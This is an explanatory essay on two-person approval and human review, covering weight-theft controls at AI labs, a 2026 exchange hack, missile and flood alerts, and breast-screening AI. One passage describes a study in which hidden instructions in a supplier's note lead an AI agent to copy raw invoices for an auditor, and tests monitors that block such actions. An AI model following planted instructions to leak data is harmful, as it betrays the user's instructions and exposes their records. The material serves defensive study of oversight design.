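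Current US security standards mostly let each organisation decide whether to require dual authorisation. Besides the controls on privileged commands and system changes, NIST's catalogue includes dual authorisation for deleting audit records, destroying backups and wiping storage media. These are sensible places for it, because an insider who can erase the logs can hide what he did, and one who can also destroy the backups can make the damage permanent. But NIST includes none of these controls in its standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so an agency can meet the baseline without using dual authorisation for any of them.

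### AI model weights

An AI company's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. One employee with the right access could in principle steal them in a single file transfer. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the developer can't take the copy back.

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter level of protection, ASL-3, to its most capable model at the time. The company listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so stealing them would take either a long time or an unusual amount of traffic, which gives monitoring a chance to detect the theft. The limit still works when an approver has been careless, and it also applies to a hacker who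 never asks for approval.

Shortly before activating these measures, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 must withstand. The exclusion covers people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it. Critics objected that these people are the best placed to steal the weights. Two-party authorisation still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough to stop them.

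*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, had gone further the year before. It set out five levels of security, each for a stronger attacker, and placed insider threats at the third, alongside criminal syndicates. It recommended control by more than one person, along with keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and restricting the software through which anyone can use them.

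Two-party authorisation for copying a model's weights needs other controls alongside it, because every server that answers customers' questions has to load the weights, usually with no person involved. The rule can cover an engineer who asks to copy the files, but not someone who changes the serving software to send them elsewhere. The company would also need a second person to review changes to that software and to the system that installs it.

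California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. It does not require two-party control, so a developer could comply by describing another method.

### Going around the approver

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. The hackers were outsiders who could act as insiders by the time of the theft.

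Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives Binance's account of the attack. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September they used a fake job interview to get malicious code onto a second engineer's computer. From there, on 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third. Nine days later they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the first, and installed their own program on Binance's systems.

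The program ran against the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Within hours, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need to steal a key, because they could reach the service that used it.

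Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all the transfers. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the last one went through nearly four hours after the first, and that Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. Money evidently left by a route that the normal withdrawal controls didn't cover.

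In the Bybit theft, people signed a transaction they couldn't read. The published accounts of the Binance theft mention no person who approved the transfers. Even if two careful officials had examined every ordinary withdrawal, they would have had nothing to refuse, because human approval protects only the transfers that pass through it. The county has the same exposure if a technician can edit the payment file after the director and the deputy have approved it and before it reaches the bank.

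Requiring two people on the other path as well, so that no single engineer could install software that reaches the signing service, would probably have made the theft harder. But the attackers controlled two wallet engineers' computers through one internal tool, and if the second approval had needed only a click on a colleague's machine, they could have supplied it themselves. The rule would have needed approvers whose devices that tool could not reach, or a signing service that refused unusual transfers regardless of who requested them.

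## Designing an approval step that keeps attention

The finance director may be halfway through the budget when a wire transfer arrives for approval, and the last three hundred may all have been good. Telling her to concentrate changes neither circumstance, so remedies that change the approval step itself are more promising.

### Asking less often

The most direct way to reduce habituation and interruptions is to send the approver fewer requests. The county can start by limiting what the clerk can request. If the payment software accepts only account numbers that someone has already confirmed by telephone, the clerk can't pay an unconfirmed account, and the director no longer has to check every wire for one. Instead, she approves new contractors and changes of account, which come up far less often. The drawback is that genuine new contractors have to wait for the call before they can be paid.

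The county can also let through anything it can undo, such as a transfer between two of its own accounts. This is safe only if somebody notices a mistake in time to undo it.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies similar reasoning to AI agents. Actions that only read data go ahead without review, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. A reviewer may give standing approval to a routine operation, but only for a specific command or resource. AWS also warns against using a language model to classify actions by risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because text planted there could cause it to classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

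There is little evidence that this advice raises catch rates, though in theory it should help a good deal. Suppose software releases 900 of the county's 990 good wires and none of the ten bad ones. One in ten of the remaining wires would then be bad, so the director's best threshold in the earlier worked example would fall from 3.3 to 2.1 and her miss rate from 90 to 54 per cent. But the wires that software can safely release are mostly those that already looked harmless, so the remaining good wires will be harder to tell from bad ones. In Yan's study, removing eight harmless prompts saved people time but did not lead them to stop more of the unwanted actions.

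Software can also ask less often by having the user approve a whole plan. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, and a plan shows what the steps are for. But the user can approve only what the agent plans to do at that moment. If the agent later opens a document containing an attacker's instructions, it may do something outside the plan. The software therefore has to hold the agent to the plan and ask again if the agent departs from it. For a task such as finding out why a test fails, nobody knows the steps in advance, so the user must either approve a vague plan or answer many more prompts.

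### Showing consequences

Even an attentive approver can't stop a harmful request if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to object unless she knows how the agent made the file.

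The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
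| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface showed a sentence above the decision buttons. In the auditor's case, it said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether this broke the instructions.

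Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. As the prompts grew fuller, the volunteers refused more legitimate requests, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Their sensitivity in the earlier model rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last interface.

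When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with the last interface, the same number as with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Even when the violation was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, volunteers using the last interface approved 7 of 40 requests.

Half of the requests were unsafe, so people would probably miss a larger share of the unsafe ones in ordinary use, where they are rare. Reading also takes time. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on them with the last interface and 14 with the short description. Spending that long on each prompt is reasonable for a few important requests, but a programmer who gets a prompt every few minutes will soon stop reading them.

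The accuracy of the sentence also depends on the software that writes it. The researchers designed a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as lacking evidence. When the researchers let it block actions automatically, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Automatic blocking therefore looks more effective than any of the prompts, although the monitor had a complete record of each run. When part of the record was missing, the agent completed only 77 per cent of legitimate tasks.

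### Making consent take work

An approver can consent by reflex if consenting takes only a single tap. Many online services confirm a login by sending a message with an "approve" button to the user's phone. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from the Western Australian government, describes how criminals with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of these messages. The victim may approve one by accident, to make them stop, or because she assumes it came from her own login.

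Microsoft deals with this through number matching, in which the user must type the number shown on the login screen into her phone. If a criminal starts the login, the number appears on his screen, so the victim doesn't know what to type. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends the method.

Showing the user a code on both screens and asking whether they match works much less well than having her type it. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people compare codes for 24 logins each. The participants accepted more than 95 per cent of genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. The experiment didn't include typing, so it can't show how much better typing is. But a user has to read a code to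 type it, whereas she can easily confirm a match without paying attention.

Typing the number takes a few seconds, and people may not mind. In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in Just Tap Push based Authentication* (2023), people copied something from the login screen to the phone, such as a shape or a direction, and rated several versions about as highly as a single tap. Number matching still fails if a criminal calls the victim, pretends to be from technical support and reads out the number.

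The county could use the same idea for wires by having the director type the amount and account number herself. The software would compare her entries with the clerk's and hold the payment if they differed. It would catch a mistyped digit even if she never noticed it. If Citigroup had required an official to type the amount from the customer's instruction, the official would have entered $280, and the software would have held the $81 trillion payment.

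Retyping the payment details works only if the director types them from the contract or invoice without seeing the clerk's entry. If the clerk's figures are on her screen, she can copy them without thinking, mistakes included. Retyping won't expose a forged invoice, because she and the clerk will both enter the criminal's account number. The reasoning behind the method is sound, but there seems to be no published test of it for payment approvals, so it isn't clear how many errors it would catch or how often approvers would find a way to copy the clerk's figures.

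A third kind of work for the second approver is to record her decision before she sees the first person's. This prevents priming only until she sees the other decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists sometimes received deliberately wrong advice from an AI system. When the advice came first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they judged first, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of those who saw the advice first would have made the same mistake without it. Still, judging first seems to give little protection if people can change their decisions afterwards.

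The county should therefore keep the deputy treasurer's first answer and send any disagreement with the director to a third person. This takes more staff time and delays more good payments, but it prevents either official from settling a disagreement by giving way. Showing the reasons for a recommendation may also help. According to AuntMinnieEurope, both error rates fell by about half when the AI system highlighted the parts of the image behind its advice, presumably because the radiologists could check for themselves whether anything was there.

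### Keeping approvers in practice

An approver who almost never sees a bad request learns to expect none. Airports try to counter this problem in baggage screening with software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. When an officer reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was one of the planted images. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about inserting artificial signals to improve the work of radar monitors and factory inspectors.

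Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) provide the largest body of evidence in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The software aimed to insert a threat image into the X-rays of 2.9 per cent of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so planted images can identify who needs more training.

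The study had no comparison group without planted images, so it doesn't show that planting threats makes officers catch more real ones. Detection of the planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was better skill and how much was familiarity with images the officers had seen before. Officers found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted threats, perhaps partly because some planted images look artificial. A high score on planted cases can therefore overstate how well someone will do against a real threat.

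The worked example suggests that planting fake bad wires would help modestly. If the county adds 30 fakes a year to the thousand wires the director reviews, bad wires rise from 1 to nearly 4 per cent of what she sees. If she minds missing a fake as much as missing a real one, her best threshold falls from 3.3 to 2.6, and her miss rate from 90 to 73 per cent. She would also refuse about five good wires a year instead of one every two years. The improvement would disappear if she could recognise the fakes.

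Thirty fakes a year would also give little information about the director's own performance. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images to compare officers with even moderate reliability, and at least twice as many to justify a decision about one officer's job. At 30 a year, the county would need more than three years to reach 100. It would also have to make sure that a fake wire she approved could never reach the bank.

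Rotating duties mainly helps people who have to watch for long spells. Officers at the airport in the study changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which officers' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy, at first by 2 per cent and then faster. Someone who approves four wires a day has no long spell to break up, but changing her duties every few months gives a dishonest clerk less time to learn which approver doesn't read. However, each new approver starts out knowing less about the contractors and may miss an oddity that the previous one would have recognised.

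### Adding an automated check

Software can check every request without lapses in attention. The best evidence on combining it with human reviewers comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to reading supported by an AI system, which gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, on scans scoring 8 or more, marks around suspicious areas.

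*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years.

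| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in 44 per cent fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. The result for missed cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 12 per cent fewer later diagnoses with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was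 not much worse on this measure, but doesn't show that it was better. The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, though some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill.

The AI system probably helped partly by directing the second radiologist to the scans where cancer was common. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 80,000 women in the trial and found 72 cancers per 1,000 scans among those with a score of 10 and one per 1,000 among the rest. The marks may also have helped, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

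The standard reading was also weaker than two independent checks, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment and was therefore primed by it. The advantage of AI support might have been smaller against two radiologists who read separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist with the AI system found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9 per cent more.

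### Relaxing when software has passed a case

A radiologist who knows that the software found nothing may look less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, the median reader found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers' eyes rested on these scans fewer times and more briefly when they used the system. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many scans that the system got wrong.

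The software may still help overall, because it may catch more cancers than the reader misses by relaxing. Suppose a reader misses 29 per cent of cancers alone and 61 per cent of those that the software has cleared, and acts on every correct alarm. If the software misses 15 per cent of cancers, about 9 per cent get past both. That is about twice as many as if she had stayed alert, but far fewer than the 29 per cent she would miss alone. She does worse with the software than without it only if it misses more than about 48 per cent of cancers.

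Software that can block a request by itself is safer still. Even if the approver agrees to everything the software passes, the combined miss rate is no higher than the software's own, which in Anthropic's study was far lower than the testers'. Trusting the software is more dangerous when it only advises and the approver is already good at spotting bad requests, or when it misses most of one kind of bad request, because an approver who trusts it will miss that kind too.

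The MASAI results already include the effect of any drop in the radiologists' attention during the trial. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whose scans the system put in the riskiest 1 per cent or so, although they were told to recall all of these except obvious false alarms. This shows that they questioned the system's alarms, but not that they looked carefully at scans without one. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the researchers are now reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original scans.

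Reliance could also grow with time, as Lång and colleagues warned. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found a growth that can become cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before they began using the system, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is an early warning but doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

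Training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model made doctors' reasoning less accurate even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. People can also rely too much on colleagues. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

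A county that installs fraud-detection software could put some of its fake wires among the payments that the software has passed. The director would then have a reason to keep reading those payments, and the county could measure how many of the fakes she misses.

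## Deciding when one approver is not enough

A bank that has improved its approval screen and installed fraud-detection software still has to decide whether to pay a second person to approve each payment. She is worth paying for if she prevents losses greater than the cost of her check, which is true when

p × L × (m − j) > C.

Here p is the share of requests that are dangerous, and L is the loss if one goes ahead. A single approver misses a share m of the dangerous requests, and two approvers both miss a share j. C is the loss per request from adding the second check, including the second approver's time, the delay to good requests and the harm from good requests she wrongly refuses.

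Suppose one payment in 10,000 is dangerous, the loss from each one missed is $10 million, and a single approver misses half of them. The bank would lose an average of $1,000 per payment with no approver and $500 with one. If two approvers miss payments independently, together they miss a quarter of the dangerous ones, so the second approver saves $250 per payment. With high dependence, they miss 37.5 per cent and the second approver saves $125. If the loss is $100,000 instead, the savings fall to $2.50 and $1.25 respectively.

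| Miss rate of one approver | $10 million loss, independent | $10 million loss, high dependence | $100,000 loss, independent | $100,000 loss, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $45 | $0.90 | $0.45 |
| 50% | $250 | $125 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 86.4% | $118 | $59 | $1.18 | $0.59 |

A second approver who is as good as the first catches the most errors when each has a miss rate of 50 per cent. When the rate is much lower, the first approver leaves little to catch, and when it is much higher, the second misses most of what the first leaves.

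Suppose the second approver's time costs a dollar a minute and she spends five minutes on each payment, slightly less than nurses in the Sydney study spent on a double check. Suppose also that she wrongly holds up 2 per cent of good payments, at a cost of $100 each, and that waiting for her costs an average of $1 per payment. Her check then costs about $8 per payment, which is worth spending on the $10 million payments but not on the $100,000 ones, whether or not the approvers are independent.

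The bank can use the same calculation to compare a second approver with other remedies. A better screen that cut the single approver's miss rate from 50 to 25 per cent would also save $250 per payment, and would take no extra staff time once installed. If the bank installed that screen first, adding an independent second approver who used it too would save only about $188 per payment.

### What changes the answer

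L is the loss that remains after the bank has recovered what it can. If the bank can fully reverse a $10 million error 99 times in 100, the average loss is $100,000, and the $8 check is no longer worthwhile. This is the main reason to reserve second approvals for actions that nobody can undo. However, the average understates how much a loss matters when the organisation could not survive it. A small bank that would fail after losing $10 million should be willing to spend more than $250 to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim.

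The number of requests doesn't directly affect whether a second approver is worthwhile, because the savings and the costs both grow with it. But approvers have limited attention. If a company gets 10,000 requests a day and has five approvers working eight-hour shifts, each request gets about 14 seconds. If the company then requires two approvals without hiring anyone, each approver has about seven seconds per request and will probably miss more. The company should base its decision on the miss rates it expects at that pace, not the rates people achieve with plenty of time.

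Malice affects nearly every term. A second approver may deter thieves, which lowers p. If all the dangerous payments in the example were thefts and she deterred three-quarters of them, she would save about $440 per payment, compared with $250 if she deterred nobody. But a thief may know when she approves without reading, in which case she catches nothing and helps only by deterring others. He will also request as much as he can, so L should be the largest payment the system allows, not the average one. If payments above $100,000 need a second approval, he may make several of $99,000, so the bank also has to limit the daily total.

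### When the danger rate is a guess

The bank can plant fake requests to estimate its approvers' miss rates, but not to estimate how often real requests are dangerous. Its payment history may not help much either. If none of its last 1,000 payments was dangerous, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For payments with a possible loss of $100,000, an independent second approver could therefore save between nothing and $75 per payment. Her check costs $8, so the bank can't decide from this estimate whether to hire her.

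It is often easier to ask how common danger would have to be for the check to pay for itself. Rearranging the test gives

p = C / (L × (m − j)).

For the $10 million payments, an $8 check breaks even at a danger rate of about one payment in 310,000 with independence, or about one in 160,000 with high dependence. Few banks could be confident that their rate is lower, so the decision is easy even though the rate is a guess. For the $100,000 payments, the break-even rate is about one in 3,100 with independence, or about one in 1,600 with high dependence. A bank could reasonably believe that its true rate is above or below these figures.

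The bank may not have to treat all the smaller payments alike. Suppose one payment in twenty goes to a new account, and these include 80 per cent of the dangerous payments. A payment to a new account is then 16 times as likely to be dangerous as the average payment, and a second approver saves $40 on each if she is independent of the first, or $20 if her dependence is high. On the other payments she saves about 50 cents at best. The bank should have her check payments to new accounts and leave the rest to one person.

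### The false missile alert in Hawaii

The same test applies to public alerts, but delay costs much more, because people may need the time to reach safety.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night staff, so he was not there to oversee his own officers.

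The night supervisor called the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack. One officer later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test version, then clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

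The FCC found that no rule required the officer who sent Hawaii's false alert to check with a colleague or get a supervisor's approval. The software showed the same confirmation prompt for tests and real alerts, and did not display the message text again. Hawaii was also running an unusually large number of unannounced drills. The FCC could not interview the officer, so it did not determine whether he believed the attack was real or picked the wrong item by accident.

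A clearer confirmation question would have helped only if the officer sent the alert by accident. In the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018) recommended that the software ask whether the officer wanted to send a "real world" missile alert. This might stop an officer who meant to send a test, but one who believed a missile was coming would still click "yes". A second officer would probably have prevented either mistake, because the others on duty knew it was an exercise. In the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) says that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

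This was an unusually good case for a second approver. A false alert would frighten a whole state, and the officer's colleagues were in the same room, so asking one of them would have taken seconds. But the benefit depends on who the two people are. Oliveira found that this officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that his colleagues were uncomfortable having him in a two-person team. If another officer had made the mistake and asked him to approve the alert, he might well have agreed.

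The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced the same day that it now required two people to activate or verify missile alerts, including tests. Ige (2018) said in *Governor's Address to the State* that the rule covered all television, radio and wireless alerts. According to Wiley, two authorised warning officers would have to sign in and validate every alert and test.

Oliveira wanted the software to enforce the rule by requiring a supervisor's password. This would make the second check harder to skip, but it could delay a real warning if no supervisor was available. Civil Beat's *Hawaii fires man who sent out false missile alert, top administrator resigns* (2018) reports that both shift supervisors were in the hallway when the drill began. For urgent warnings, it is safer to accept approval from any second qualified officer.

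The FCC's final recommendations were narrower than Hawaii's rule. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC wanted more than one qualified person to validate missile alerts, other high-impact alerts affecting a large share of the population, and all tests. It did not ask for this on every alert, which would have been a much larger task. According to Fowlkes's *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018), officials had sent more than 35,000 wireless alerts in about five years. The National Weather Service had sent well over 33,000 of them, or about 18 a day. Most of these covered areas much smaller than a state, and many warned of dangers that were already close.

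### The late flood alert in Kerr County

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) puts the county's death toll at 117, including 37 children, with two people still missing that September.

At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatcher to send an alert telling people in the town of Hunt to find higher ground. The county could send alerts through CodeRED, a system that messaged the phones of people who had signed up. In a recording reviewed for CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*, the dispatcher answers that a supervisor has to approve the alert. The approval rule seemed to explain the delay, and Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* still repeated this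 account a year later.

The sheriff's testimony to state legislators suggests a different explanation. According to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025), a sergeant approved the alert at 4:23, one minute after the request, but the county didn't send it until 5:01. Between the request and the alert, the two dispatchers on duty handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio transmissions, about one every 14 seconds. When a legislator asked why the alert had not gone out sooner, the reply was that the dispatchers "were overwhelmed", according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4*.

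The records conflict on when the alert went out. The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025) cites city records showing that the Kerrville police chief received it at 5:02, which fits the testimony. But county records that the Tribune obtained later show an alert to 1,113 users at 4:40. Even if the earlier time is right, sending the alert took 17 minutes, while approving it took one minute.

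The river gauge at Hunt read about 10 feet at 3 a.m. and 37.5 feet at 5:10, an average rise of about two and a half inches a minute. At that rate, the water would have risen two and a half inches while the sergeant was deciding, and eight feet between his approval and 5:01.

The rule may have delayed the alert by more than that one minute. If the dispatcher could have sent the alert as soon as the firefighter asked, she might have finished it before taking the next call. Instead she had to set it aside, wait for an answer and come back to it while calls came in from people trapped by the water. This is speculation, since nobody has published an account of what she did in those minutes. But she would have had one less task if the sergeant who approved the alert could also have sent it.

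Much of the delay came before anyone requested the alert. The weather service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14, and the sheriff testified that by 3:30 he would have considered the situation "all hands on deck". The firefighter made his request at 4:22. The Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* reports that the county judge, who led emergency management, and the emergency coordinator both slept through those hours. A deputy reached the sheriff at about 4:20. Removing the approval rule would not have put anyone on duty with the time and authority to decide that the county needed an alert.

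A second approval for flood alerts is hard to justify under the cost test. Suppose one alert in five is unnecessary and does $50,000 worth of harm in disruption and lost trust. If two approvers would each independently miss half of these, adding the second saves an average of $2,500 per alert. But it also delays the other four alerts in five, which people need. If each minute of delay to a needed alert does $10,000 worth of harm, a minute's wait costs an average of $8,000 per alert, so the second approval is worth having only if it takes less than about 19 seconds. The dollar figures are invented, but a minute's delay in a fast flood could easily do more harm than this.

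People who receive too many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them. The Associated Press reports in *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (KTBB, 2026) that local officials said after the 2025 flood that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf". When the region flooded again in July 2026, the county sent four wireless alerts in one morning and sounded new sirens. One Kerrville resident told the reporters that people would rather have too many warnings, but she had just been through two floods and may feel differently after several years of false alarms.

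Kerr County has since been writing procedures for who may trigger a siren, under what conditions and through what chain of communication. If the chain includes someone who may be asleep, the procedures will also need to name someone who can act without that person.

### Stopping and correcting an alert

The staff in Hawaii knew within about two minutes that their missile alert was false. By 8:10 the agency's director had spoken to Pacific Command, which confirmed there was no launch. But no correction reached the phones and televisions that had carried the warning until 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the alert.

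At 8:12 a colleague told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it. In Oliveira's account, he just sat there, and another officer took his mouse and cancelled the alert. This stopped it from reaching more phones, but people who had already seen it received no message that it was false. The agency had no procedure or prepared text for telling them. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but many people would not have seen it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concludes that neither the alert nor the delay would have happened with reasonable safeguards.

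Part of the delay came from seeking an unnecessary approval. Oliveira found that the agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before sending the correction. Staff first called FEMA at 8:26, got through at 8:30, and agreed on the type of message in 45 seconds. Consulting FEMA took only about five of the 38 minutes. The agency lost more time because it had not planned how to correct a false alert.

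A fast correction might have helped more than a second approver. If the harm from a false alert is proportional to how long people believe it, correcting it after three minutes instead of 38 cuts the harm by 92 per cent. An independent second approver who misses half of all errors would halve the average harm from false alerts. This comparison may overstate the benefit of a fast correction, because much of the harm may happen in the first few minutes, when people are running for shelter or driving too fast. But a prepared message takes very little effort and doesn't delay real warnings.

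Stopping an alert and telling people they are safe need different rules. If an officer wrongly cancels a real missile alert, some people may never receive it, but those who have seen it will stay under cover. If he wrongly announces that there is no missile, people may leave their shelters just before it lands. It therefore makes sense to let one officer stop the spread of an alert that looks false, and to require two officers and a call to the military before an all-clear. In Hawaii this would have added little delay, because the agency had the military's answer three minutes after the alert.

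The agency fixed these problems by creating a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds and preparing a message for correcting false alerts. If the two-person rule covers every alert on television, radio and phones, as the governor said, it presumably covers corrections too. In that case, the agency needs two qualified officers on duty at all times, or the rule could delay the correction of a false alert.

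### Where regulators have drawn the line

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a two-person check compulsory for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. This software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. An organisation using it may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

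The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This broad exception covers some of the most important uses of the technology, so people's protection will depend heavily on what national legislatures decide. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for this group of high-risk systems.

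It is reasonable to require two people to check a facial recognition match before police act on it. A wrongful arrest does serious harm that an apology won't undo. The software discards nearly all the faces it scans, so people have to check only the matches, and the police can often wait a minute for a second opinion. When they can't, for example because an armed suspect is about to board a train, there is a case for letting one person approve.

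The second check may catch less than the legislators hoped. Face recognition software searching a large database will sometimes return a stranger who looks very much like the suspect. Two officers who compare the same pair of photographs may both be fooled, even if neither knows what the other decided. An officer who looked for other evidence, such as whether the matched person was in prison on the day of the crime, would be much less likely to repeat the first officer's mistake. The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately but allows them to use the same evidence.

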